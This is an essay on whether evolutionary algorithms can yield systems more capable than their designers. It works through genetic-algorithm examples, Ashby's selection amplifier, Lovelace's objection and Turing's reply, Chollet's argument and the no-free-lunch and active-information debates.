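# Can evolutionary selection produce systems more capable than their designers?

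## What would count as a system more capable than its designer?

Evolutionary computation is a branch of computer science that borrows the mechanism of natural selection. A program copies a collection of candidate solutions with changes, scores the copies, and repeats the process with the better ones. Several researchers developed the idea independently in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly as an aid to engineering, and their successors have applied it to circuits, antennas, game strategies and computer programs. The results bear on the old philosophical question of whether something can be more capable than its maker. Evolutionary programs are an unusual test of this because their makers write only the procedure, which then finds the solution.

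The British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby asked this question about chess. His paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", which the bibliography at ashby.info dates to 1952, distinguishes two ways a machine may beat its designer. It may calculate more, examining continuations that he has no time to consider, or it may have better judgement, choosing good moves on grounds that he never gave it. Ashby was interested in the judgement. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an encyclopaedia entry on his ideas, also uses chess as its example. A programmer who lists all the "good" moves in advance gets a machine no better than himself, but if the machine computes more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures, it may decide better than he can. The entry combines Ashby's two routes, since computing more alternatives is only calculation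 and remembering what worked is the beginning of judgement.

Ashby concluded that a machine can be more capable than its designer if it can take in information the designer did not supply. An evolutionary algorithm takes in such information every time it scores a candidate.

### One generation by hand

People supply three parts of an evolutionary algorithm. The representation is the encoding of candidates, which determines the search space, or everything the search could find. The evaluator is the test, simulation or contest that gives each candidate its fitness, a score that determines how much the candidate contributes to the next generation. The variation operator is the rule for making a changed copy from one or more parents. The computer then repeatedly scores the population, picks parents with a bias towards the fitter ones, makes changed copies, and replaces the old population with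 the copies.

In the standard textbook *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell works through an example small enough to follow on paper. The population is four strings of eight bits, initially random, and each string's fitness is the number of ones in it.

| String | Fitness | Expected number of times chosen as parent |
|---|---|---|
| A: 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B: 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C: 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
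| D: 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The right-hand column is each string's fitness divided by the population's average, which is 12/4 = 3. The program picks parents at those rates by spinning a simulated roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its fitness. In Mitchell's example, four spins pick B and D as one pair and B and C as the other. A is fitter than C but drops out by chance.

Next, each pair of parents undergoes crossover with probability 0.7, swapping everything after a randomly chosen position. B and D swap after the first bit and produce 10110100 and 01101110. B and C happen not to cross, so their offspring start as exact copies. Each bit then has a small chance of mutating, or flipping. In this example, the sixth bit of B and D's first offspring flips from one to zero, giving 10110000, and the first bit of the copy of B flips from one to zero, giving 01101110. The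 new population is 10110000, 01101110, 00100000 and 01101110, with fitnesses 3, 5, 1 and 5. The average fitness has risen from 12/4 to 14/4, although the best string of the old population, B with its six ones, is gone.

Selection produced all of the gain in this generation. The four chosen parents, counting B twice, hold 16 ones, against 12 in the starting population, so selection alone added four. Crossover moves ones between strings without changing their total, and the two mutations removed two ones. But all four starting strings end in a zero, so crossover cannot put a one in the eighth position, and without mutation no string could ever have more than seven ones.

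A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every candidate and specifies which candidates are one variation step apart. If each step flips one bit, the landscape of Mitchell's problem is a single smooth hill, because every string except 11111111 has at least one flip that raises its fitness. Harder problems have local peaks, which are candidates that no single step improves even though better ones exist elsewhere.

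This procedure is a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that John Holland and his students developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. Practitioners have never agreed on a strict definition, but most use the name for a method with a population of strings, selection by fitness, crossover and random mutation. Holland wanted to study adaptation in general, while others at the time were working on engineering problems. Ingo Rechenberg, for example, tuned the parameters of airfoils with a "population" of one parent and one mutated offspring.

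In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs, or structures that a program can build, instead of strings of fixed length. Koza (2008), in *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming*, describes it as breeding better candidates over many generations by natural selection, using crossover, mutation, and analogues of gene duplication and deletion. Mitchell's eight-bit strings allow only 256 candidates, but duplication and deletion let a program grow or shrink, so it can acquire parts that no member of the first population had room for.

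### Calvin's Darwin machine

The neuroscientist William Calvin coined the term "Darwin machine" in 1987, by analogy with the Turing machine, for any process that improves patterns by repeated variation, selection and inheritance. He wanted a description that would cover species, the immune system and possibly thought, without presupposing genes. Calvin (1997), in *The Six Essentials?*, reduced this description to six requirements. The table lists each requirement alongside what meets it in the eight-bit example.

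| Calvin's essential | In the eight-bit genetic algorithm |
|---|---|
| A pattern | A string of bits |
| Copying of the pattern | Offspring take their bits from their parents |
| Variants that arise partly by chance | Random crossover points and bit flips |
| Competition for a limited work space | Four places in each generation |
| A many-sided environment that biases the competition | Only a single fixed count of ones |
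| New variants arise mostly around the more successful patterns | Fitter strings become parents more often |

So an ordinary genetic algorithm has five of the six in full, and the sixth, the environment, in a much reduced form. Calvin's example of an environment is a lawn, where watering, cutting, fertilizer and frost all affect which grass spreads. A genetic algorithm usually reduces all such influences to a single score, calculated the same way throughout the run. Designers do this out of habit. The method doesn't require it, since candidates can instead be evaluated by competing against each other.

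Calvin wrote that Holland's algorithm "comes close" to what he had in mind. His reservation was that Holland had built in recombination, which Calvin counted among five further features that affect the speed or stability of evolution but aren't necessary to it. He also called the list unsettled. Biologists often use a shorter one, Richard Lewontin's three conditions of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Calvin's version emphasizes the last row of the table. Variants are small changes to something that already works, and most are worse than the parent, but the few that are better become the source of the next round. A process that restarted from the same point every time would have variation and selection but would not accumulate improvements.

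Calvin claimed only that we can expect a process to improve its patterns repeatedly if it has all six and no obvious problem with stability or relative speed. How far the patterns improve, and in what respect, is a separate question.

### Four standards

"More capable than its designer" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about whether evolution has produced such a system often use different meanings.

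1. The result is better than the designer could make by hand.
2. The result beats the designer at the task.
3. The result beats the best humans at the task.
4. The result is more capable than the designer across many tasks.

The by-hand standard compares two products, for example an evolved timetable and the one its programmer would have drawn up. It suits things that do not compete against anyone, such as antennas. It also needs a time limit, because a designer with unlimited patience could carry out the algorithm on paper and produce whatever the computer produced. The useful comparison is with what the designer could produce by ordinary skill in a reasonable time.

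Beating the designer at the task can take very little, though it sounds like a stronger achievement. To multiply two four-digit numbers by the school method, a person works out sixteen single-digit products and adds them up with the carries. A pocket calculator gives the answer at once and without mistakes, so it beats the engineers who built it, but nobody concludes that it is cleverer than they are. They gave it the procedure it follows, and with enough paper they could reproduce any of its answers. The calculator wins only by calculating more, which is Ashby's uninteresting case. Early writers on computer chess expected the same of their machines. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) allowed that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program, and added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily weaken its play.

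The calculator also beats the best human arithmeticians, so the best-human standard is not always demanding either. It becomes demanding for tasks where human skill has been the limit, such as inventing a circuit. Genetic programming researchers usually judge results by whether they are "human-competitive". *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, which sets out criteria that John Koza and his co-workers developed in their books, requires a result to earn the label regardless of having been produced by a machine, so being interesting to machine-intelligence researchers is not enough. That is sensible, but "competitive" need not mean "better". *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* counts 36 such results, and in 14 of them the evolved entity infringes a twentieth-century patent or duplicates the patented invention's function. Reinventing a patented device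 matches its inventor. It may well surpass what the programmer could have invented, in which case it meets the by-hand standard without exceeding the best humans.

When people call one person more intelligent than another, they usually mean better at solving a range of problems, including problems that neither has met before. None of the capabilities above meets that standard. An evolved antenna is a bent piece of wire, even if it outperforms every antenna that living engineers have designed. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as adaptability, and argues from a mathematical model of causal learning that the bottom-up organisation of living things adapts more efficiently than a static, top-down design. Popular Science (2006) similarly concluded from the first machine Koza built that a machine's intelligence depends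 as much on adaptability as on accuracy.

The hard part of the many-tasks standard is choosing the tasks. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) warned that chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain. The value of a chess position can jump when one piece moves one square, whereas most natural systems change more smoothly, so chess is a poor sample of the problems such a brain would face. The editor's introduction to the reprint of his papers objects that tests drawn from everyday life favour humans, because genes and decades of learning have prepared them for that environment. A list of sums would favour the calculator just as unfairly. Any claim that a system is more capable across the board therefore depends on a list of tasks that nobody has tailored to the system or its designers, and that preferably includes tasks the designers did not foresee.

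### Who the designer is

The designer of an evolutionary algorithm is whoever supplies the representation, the variation operator and the evaluator. In the eight-bit example, the designer also supplies the answer, since anyone who writes "count the ones" already knows that 11111111 will score highest. The interesting cases are problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Anderson, 2014) gives several, including finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, where the evaluator measures each route's length, and scheduling examinations, where it counts the clashes. Someone can write an evaluator for such a problem without knowing a good solution, or even whether one exists.

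That still leaves the designer with a great deal of influence. The political scientist Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose on every turn to cooperate or defect. Mitchell (1995) explains in *Genetic Algorithms* that each strategy specified a move for each of the 64 possible histories of the last three turns, with six more bits for an imaginary history to start from. These 70 bits allow 2^70 strategies, roughly a thousand billion billion, which is far too many to try one by one. Selection determined which strategies emerged, but Axelrod limited their memory to three turns and chose the opponents against which they were scored.

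The word "designer" is better kept for people. The introduction to Ashby's reprinted papers uses it more widely, counting a machine's true designer as the explicit designer together with the environment that sends the machine information. Ashby wondered how to divide the responsibility. The index to his journal at ashby.info has an entry on machines that a designer only partly determines, which states that the designer's fraction has a meaning only if no variety is lost between designer and machine. The wide definition is a reasonable account of where a design comes from, but it is useless for deciding whether a maker can be exceeded, because it includes everything that shaped the machine in the "designer", and nothing could exceed that. A trained language model that writes the variants is an awkward case, since it carries over the work of many authors who had no part in setting up the search.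 A result may then exceed the people who ran the search and still owe much of its quality to those authors.

Even when a result clearly exceeds its designer, selection may not be the reason. A calculator is better at arithmetic than its engineers, and no selection went into it. The simplest check is to draw candidates at random from the same representation, score them with the same evaluator, and see how long it takes to find one as good. In Mitchell's eight-bit example, random drawing is faster than the genetic algorithm. It finds 11111111 after 256 tries on average. The genetic algorithm has to wait for a mutation in the eighth position, and at her rate of one flip per thousand bits, with four strings in a generation, that takes about 250 generations on average, or a thousand scored strings. With a hundred bits, random drawing would need about 10^30 tries, and only a search that keeps its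 partial successes has any prospect of finishing.

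## Why have people argued that a maker cannot be exceeded?

The best-known version of the argument goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Taken literally, the second remark sets no upper limit, since it only promises that the engine will do anything we can tell it to do. Critics of machine intelligence have nevertheless built an argument on the two remarks together:

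1. A machine does only what its program orders.
2. Programmers can order only what they know how to do.
3. So a machine can do nothing that its programmer does not know how to do.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, accepted that a machine's basic rules never change, but denied that knowing the rules means knowing what follows from them. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assuming that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Euclid's axioms fit on a page, but mathematicians spent two thousand years working out what follows from them. Similarly, a programmer can know how to set up a search without knowing the methods it will find.

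The objection persisted after Turing answered it. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man*, still maintained that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of its data and program, and that someone must tell it how to do a task as well as what to do. The first claim is correct, but it limits a computer's ability only if somebody already knows those consequences. As for the second, a genetic algorithm needs detailed instructions for copying, scoring and choosing, but not for solving the problem itself.

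Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes. He expected his critic to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. This part of his reply is weaker than it looks, because surprise shows only that the designer did not know the output in advance, not that the output is better than the designer's own work. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its output for new numbers from its earlier results. Nobody would call that program more capable than Turing at anything.

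Turing's remarks on learning bear more directly on evolution. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had lacked evidence that machines could learn, and added that the engine she described, given enough storage and speed, could have imitated any digital machine that does. He proposed to build a simple "child" machine and educate it. Since nobody would get the child right at the first attempt, the experimenter would try one, change it, and see whether the new one learned better. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the child's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The rules governing the process stay fixed while the machine learns and discards others, and he compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States.

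Turing hoped to go faster than natural selection, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a mutation that cures it. That is sensible engineering, but it is a poor test of whether selection can exceed a designer, because a good part of the improvement is then ordinary design. Answering Lovelace's objection requires a process in which nobody knows beforehand which changes will help.

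### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He argued that machines do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them dangerous as well as useful. His main example was programs that already played checkers (draughts).

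The simplest such program gives fixed numerical weights to factors like the number of pieces and their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program stops periodically to review the recorded games, works out which weights would have best distinguished wins from losses, and continues playing with those weights. The programmer supplies the list of factors and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the games determine the weights. Wiener reported that after some hours of training these programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, though at chess they were only fair amateurs.

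The programs were also clumsy in the endgame. Wiener attributed this to most of them using one strategy throughout the game, which suited a crowded board better than a nearly empty one. Practice could not fix the problem, because a program with a single set of weights could not store a separate policy for endgames. The programs played the middle game better than their designers, but the designers' choice to use a single set of weights still limited them in the endgame.

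Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that learned, which American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* counts among the earliest successes of artificial intelligence. He replied to Wiener in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie". In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that it derives by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which newspaper readers of the time would have understood as direct disagreement.

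Samuel was right if "put in" means that everything the machine does follows from its program and data. But the phrase can also mean that the programmer had the skill and handed it over, and a program that beats its programmer is a counterexample to that. If a checkers program learns entirely by playing against copies of itself, the result of every game follows from the rules of checkers and the program, without any outside input. The programmer may still lose to it, because he has never worked those results out.

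This case also bears on Ashby's condition that the machine must take in information its designer did not supply. That information has to include facts that follow from what the designer wrote but that the designer did not know. Otherwise the condition would exclude every evolutionary algorithm that scores candidates with a simulation, since the designer wrote the simulation and every score follows from it.

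Samuel's later comments suggest that he never doubted what machines could do. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, discussed an earlier paper in which Wiener had been quite relaxed about computers because he thought they would always be far inferior to the brain. Samuel objected that Wiener had mistaken the difficult for the impossible. He also thought Wiener's later fears were largely unjustified. In 1960 Samuel had denied that a machine has a will, but a machine doesn't need one to outplay its maker.

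### Does the improvement come from chance?

Eight years before that quarrel, Ashby had raised his chess question at one of the Macy conferences, where engineers, mathematicians, biologists and social scientists discussed feedback in machines and living things. The question also had a theological side. The editor's introduction to Ashby's reprinted papers points out that the Argument from Design, which infers a divine designer from the order in nature, assumes that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in.

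At the conference, Ashby began by conceding much of the critics' argument. He considered a designer who is a mediocre chess player and writes down rules for choosing moves. The rules will exclude some of the best moves because the designer wrongly thinks they are bad. A machine that follows these rules can never play those moves, however long it runs. To play better than the designer, it must get better moves from a source that doesn't depend on his judgment. Ashby proposed a random source, with wins and losses used to filter its output.

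Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with Wiener during the war, and Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected to the random source. They argued that randomness adds no information and that a machine that tried the possibilities in systematic order would do just as well. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson then restated the proposal so that it depended on selection and memory.

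Bigelow and Wiesner were right about randomness. Suppose that only one of a thousand sets of rules beats the designer. A machine that goes down the list finds it after about 500 trials on average, while a machine that draws sets at random, without keeping track of the ones that have failed, needs about 1,000. Drawing at random does protect against a list with all the good entries at the bottom, but it adds no knowledge of chess. Programmers rely on this whenever they run an evolutionary algorithm with a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic and produces the same numbers every time it starts from the same seed.

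Most of Ashby's argument still holds despite this objection. A systematic list of every possible set of rules is as independent of the designer's opinions as a random source is. Ashby needed candidates that the designer would have rejected, and his only mistake was thinking that they had to come from chance.

Hutchinson's version is the best of the three, and the eight-bit problem from Mitchell's textbook shows why. Start with any string, flip the first bit, and keep the change if the number of ones goes up. Otherwise flip it back. Then do the same with the second bit, and so on to the eighth. This reaches 11111111 in exactly eight trials with no randomness anywhere, whereas drawing whole strings at random takes 256 on average. Without memory it would never get more than one flip away from where it began. The gain comes from testing each change and remembering the result. (Calvin's requirement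 that variants arise partly by chance therefore looks stricter than it needs to be, at least for a search on a computer.)

The machine learns about chess from its wins and losses, and each one gives it little information. A win-or-loss result carries at most one bit, so singling out one set of rules from a thousand takes at least ten results, even if each eliminates half of the remaining candidates. Turing had noticed the same limit in teaching by reward and punishment. He remarked that a child who had to learn a poem that way would end up very sore, because the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

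### Ashby's selection amplifier

Four years later, in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", Ashby put the critic's argument in its most general form: a designer makes the device, so it can select only what he has made it to select, and therefore it can do no more than he can. Ashby called this plausible and answered it with an analogy. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have argued that no machine gives out more work than a man puts in, so no machine can amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps a factory running. The coal he moves into the furnace supplies much more energy than he spends moving it, so the law of conservation of energy still holds.

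Ashby argued that selection can also work in two stages. He regarded selection as the essence of intelligence because possible answers are so easy to produce. An equation of thirteen symbols, each drawn from a set of fifty, can be written as 73 binary digits. He calculated that if each left or right turn of a colliding molecule counts as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce any such equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. Similarly, a child who doodles a correct formula among wrong ones is not yet a mathematician, because he has not selected the correct one.

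In his numerical example, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to ring Green, a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000. Both have selected Green, and the man's one-bit choice has brought about the secretary's 15.6-bit one.

The arithmetic is right, but the example is too easy, because the telephone company has already matched every name to a number. The secretary's extra 14.6 bits come from the directory, much as the stoker's extra energy comes from the coal. An evolutionary algorithm has no directory of solutions and has to get the equivalent information by testing candidates, so the amplification takes as many tests as the search requires. The critic is still wrong, because the machine can select things far beyond anything the designer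 could have picked out himself. The designer does have to say what he wants, and whether anyone can select for abilities they cannot recognise is a separate problem about the fitness measure.

Ashby had built a machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four needles, and whenever they were not all stable at their central positions, it changed its internal settings and tried again. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and he had not foreseen which of them would steady the needles. He answered the objection that the variety still came from the designer by saying that a noisy vacuum tube could replace the table. By Bigelow's reasoning, the replacement doesn't change what the machine can find, because the selection happens when the machine rejects settings that fail.

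Ashby also offered a theorem, but it proves less than he wanted. The selecting part of such a machine keeps changing its state as long as the wanted condition is absent, so if the whole machine comes to permanent rest, it has found a solution. The theorem doesn't prove that the machine will come to rest. For that, Ashby relied on a general tendency of systems to run down to equilibrium. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby overstated this tendency in *Design for a Brain*. Some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never come to rest.

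Even a machine that is bound to settle may take too long. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values. Testing every combination would take 100^1000 trials, which no conceivable increase in speed could make practical. If each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100 × 1,000, or 100,000, trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. The bit-by-bit search for 11111111 is fast for the same reason. Ashby thought that many social and economic problems divide up in this way, at least some of the time, but he had not shown it. His answer to the critic is therefore sound in principle, but its practical value depends on whether the machine can recognise and keep partial solutions.

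### Chollet's argument from experience

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued from the historical record instead. His 2017 essay replied to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better one (quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*). Chollet answered that a single human brain cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, which he called "a purely empirical statement" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He argued that none of the billions of brains that have come and gone has done it, and that one of them would have if it were possible.

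A commenter on *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, replied that this argument would rule out solving any unsolved problem. In 1850 it would have ruled out powered flight. The argument is flawed because it treats human lives as repeated trials of one experiment, when people born later start with better tools and more knowledge. Chollet agrees about the tools. He expected civilization as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually and denied only that an individual could. But the people who set up an evolutionary search are never individuals working alone in his sense, because they use computers, programming languages and mathematics that thousands of others worked out. His claim could therefore be true and their systems could still surpass them.

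In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the wider idea that a single system cannot get further than civilization has. His main counter-example was Go. People had accumulated knowledge of the game over many generations, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed all of it in three days. AlphaGo Zero adjusted a neural network by reinforcement learning instead of evolving a population, and Go is a narrow task. The example therefore refutes the idea as a general rule but leaves open whether it holds for general intelligence. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between narrow tasks and general intelligence, and asked what would make intelligence a special case.

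He also asked why arguments like Chollet's don't rule out human beings, who are far more capable than chimpanzees. This is the most important reply for evolution, because Chollet's evidence concerns what brains can design, and natural selection doesn't design anything. Parents had offspring that varied, some of the offspring were a little more capable than their parents, and over the last few million years these differences accumulated, leading from apes to people. Every brain in that line could satisfy Chollet's statement, since none of them designed an intelligence greater than itself.

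Someone could restate the claim to cover selection by saying that nobody has ever set up an evolutionary process that produced a general intelligence greater than their own. The evidence for that version is much thinner, because it covers only the decades since the 1950s instead of the whole of human history, and the searches run in that time were tiny compared with natural evolution. Chollet's essay suggests what those searches lacked. Intelligence, he wrote, can expand only through "a co-evolution of the mind, its sensorimotor modalities, and its environment". He meant this as an objection to machines that improve by tuning their own brains, and MIRI replied that a mind might gather the experience it needs in three days rather than three decades. Applied to evolution, though, his description requires a changing environment of the kind that Calvin had in mind, which the usual genetic algorithm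 does not provide.

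## Do mathematical limits on search and information rule it out?

The arguments from Lovelace's remarks and from Chollet's historical record don't settle whether there could be a mathematical proof that evolutionary selection cannot produce systems more capable than their designers. Several theorems about search and information look as though they might provide one. The mathematics is mostly uncontroversial, so the dispute is about whether its assumptions fit an evolutionary algorithm and whether the limits are related to the designer's abilities.

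### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods over every possible problem at once. For them, a problem is a finite set of candidates, each with a score from a finite range. A search method examines the candidates one at a time, without repeats, and may use all the scores so far to choose the next one. Their theorem concerns the sum

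Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

where f is a problem, a is a search method, and d is a particular list of scores that might turn up in the first m looks. The sum over all problems is the same for every method. On average, therefore, no method finds good candidates faster than any other. A hill climber, which moves to better neighbours, is no better at finding a maximum than a method that always goes downhill.

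The smallest example has two candidates, a and b, which each score 0 or 1. That makes four possible problems.

| Score of a | Score of b | Looks to find a 1, starting with a | Looks to find a 1, starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods find a 1 at the first look in two of the four problems, and within two looks in three of the four. The searcher also learns nothing about the second score from the first. If a scores 0, the problem must be in one of the top two rows, and b is as likely to be 0 as 1. In *Simulation of biological evolution and the NFL theorems* (2009), the mathematician Meester works through the eight problems with three candidates. Blind drawing and a fixed order both have an average chance of 3/4 of finding a 1 within two looks.

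Häggström (2005) explains in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* why this has to happen. Averaging over all problems is equivalent to giving each candidate a random score, independent of the others. The searcher is then like someone looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down. No order of turning over the cards is better than any other, because the cards already turned over give no clue to which remaining card is the ace.

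Very few of these problems resemble anything people want to solve. Mitchell's count of ones is just one of the 9^256 (about 10^244) ways to give each of 256 strings a score from 0 to 8. In nearly all the others, a string's score is unrelated to its neighbours' scores. Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that the problems practitioners face are certainly not spread evenly over all the possible ones.

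William Dembski, a leading proponent of intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of being made by an intelligent agent), nevertheless applied the theorem to biology in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. He argued that natural selection can do no better than blind search unless an intelligence has matched the fitness landscape to the search. Häggström replied that if the fitnesses of different genomes were independent, changing one letter of a person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and at the human mutation rate we would all be dead. In real landscapes, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. He thought this needed no designer, because similar causes usually have similar effects.

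Häggström also answered the suggestion that averaging over all landscapes is fairest when we don't know the real one. Suppose someone tests a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences and finds that the two in each pair nearly always have similar fitness. Anyone would expect the next pair to be similar too. The uniform assumption behind the averaging rules out that conclusion, because it makes every untested score independent of the tested ones. It is therefore a very strong assumption, although it looks like assuming nothing.

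Wolpert and Macready are right that it isn't enough for a problem to have structure; the search method must also suit that structure. Designers of evolutionary algorithms often supply this match by choosing a representation in which small changes usually have small effects. But this takes only general knowledge about a kind of problem, which someone can have without knowing any of the answers. The theorem also applies to designers. An engineer who tries out designs and learns from the results is following a search method too, and over all possible problems she would do no better than chance. So the theorem cannot show that designers have an advantage over selection.

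### Active information

Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks then proposed, in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), a way to measure how much help a search receives. They start with p, the chance that blind sampling finds the target, and q, the chance that the actual search does. From these they define three quantities in bits, which the table applies to a combination lock and to a famous program by the biologist Richard Dawkins.

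| Measure | Formula | Combination lock | Weasel program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous information (difficulty for blind search) | −log2 p | 13.6 | 133.1 |
| Exogenous information (difficulty that remains) | −log2 q | 8.6 | about 0 |
| Active information (the difference) | log2(q/p) | 5.0 | about 133 |

A burglar has time for eight tries at a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Blind guessing has an 8 in 100,000 chance of success. If the burglar knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and the chance rises to 8 in 3,125. This tip halves the possibilities on each of the five wheels, so it provides five bits of active information. A false tip provides negative active information because it makes success less likely than blind guessing.

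Dawkins described the weasel program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show the difference between cumulative selection and pure chance. Its target is the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters, each of which may be a capital letter or a space. That allows 27^28 strings, about 10^40, so the endogenous information is 28 × log2 27, or about 133 bits. The program begins with a random string and copies it repeatedly with occasional errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, and then copies that one. In the run Dawkins printed, it reached the target in 43 generations. Because it almost always succeeds, q is close to 1 and nearly all of the 133 bits count as active information. (A stricter comparison would give blind search the same number of tries, but even a thousand tries would reduce its difficulty by only about ten bits.)

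Dembski and Marks analyse a version in which every correct letter is locked in place. The chance that this version has the whole phrase after Q tries is (1 − (26/27)^Q)^28, which is about one half when Q is 100. Dawkins's description doesn't include locking, so his copies can lose a correct letter, although the best of a large brood seldom does. The difference affects the program's speed but not the 133 bits.

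From examples like this, Dembski and Marks conclude that evolutionary algorithms should not be described as creating new information, since the programmer puts the information in. But another of their calculations shows that information can also enter during the search. They flip one random bit of a string at a time and keep the change if the string gets closer to the target. For a string of L bits that starts out wrong in every position, this takes L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L) flips on average. With 100 bits that is about 519 flips, compared with about 10^30 random draws. The search gains 100 bits from 519 better-or-worse comparisons, or about a fifth of a bit per comparison.

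Active information therefore includes everything the search learns from the evaluator as well as whatever the designer knew at the start. Dembski and Marks reasonably count both as knowledge from outside the search, but the designer need not have had all of that knowledge. They also make a good practical recommendation that anyone who reports an evolutionary success should also report how hard the problem would be for blind search and how much problem-specific help the program had.

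### The search for a search

If a good search needs active information, the designer has to get that information somewhere. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) argues that a designer who lacks it must first search for a good search method, and that finding one is at least as hard as solving the original problem.

Their argument treats a search as a probability distribution over candidates, giving its chance of ending at each one. If we choose evenly among all such distributions, the average chance of hitting the target is p, the same as for blind sampling, so good searches must be rare. Felsenstein and English, in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, explain a bound from a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert, which shows that at most a fraction p/q of searches can have a chance of q or better. Otherwise those searches alone would push the average above p. For example,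 if blind sampling succeeds one time in a thousand, at most one search in 500 can succeed half the time. Finding one of those searches by blind choice is a problem of at least about nine bits, and the search then provides about nine bits of active information, so the two steps together are no easier than blind sampling. The 2010 paper claims that finding a good search is harder still, with a difficulty that grows exponentially with the active information required.

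Dembski has kept developing the argument. His *Nature's Missing Law of Information* announces a 2025 monograph whose subtitle states that search processes "only redistribute existing information". He compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics, since both describe what cannot happen. In June 2025, Mind Matters summarised his position as the claim that finding the right guidance is as hard as the original search, and sometimes harder. *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity* (Dembski, 2026) presents the idea to general readers as fatal to Darwinian naturalism.

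The weak step is choosing evenly among all distributions. Felsenstein and English note that most of these "searches" ignore fitness, and some favour the worst candidates. People who set up evolutionary algorithms don't choose at random from that collection. To show how unusual selection is, Felsenstein and English imagine a bug with a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases. There are 3,000 sequences that differ from it by one base, and at each step the bug moves to the fittest of these if it is fitter than the current sequence. If the target is the single fittest sequence, the bug is about 3,001 times as likely to reach it in one step as a single random draw is.

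That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bug has examined 3,001 sequences, and the best of 3,001 random draws would be equally good. In English's simulations with completely random fitnesses, the bug typically stopped at a peak higher than 99.98 per cent of all sequences, but the best of 5,000 random draws would be about as good. On a random landscape, climbing does no better than drawing the same number of sequences at random, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires.

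The smoothness of the fitness landscape makes the most difference. If every step corrects one base, the bug always reaches the best of roughly 10^602 sequences in at most 1,000 steps, after examining about three million of them. Real landscapes are rougher, but Felsenstein and English argue that ordinary physics makes them much smoother than random ones. Forces weaken quickly with distance, so most parts of an organism have little effect on one another, and two harmful changes together usually do more harm than either alone. Felsenstein and English leave the question of whether anyone designed the laws of physics to cosmologists. An engineer who tests evolved antennas didn't design those laws, but she can still use the information they provide.

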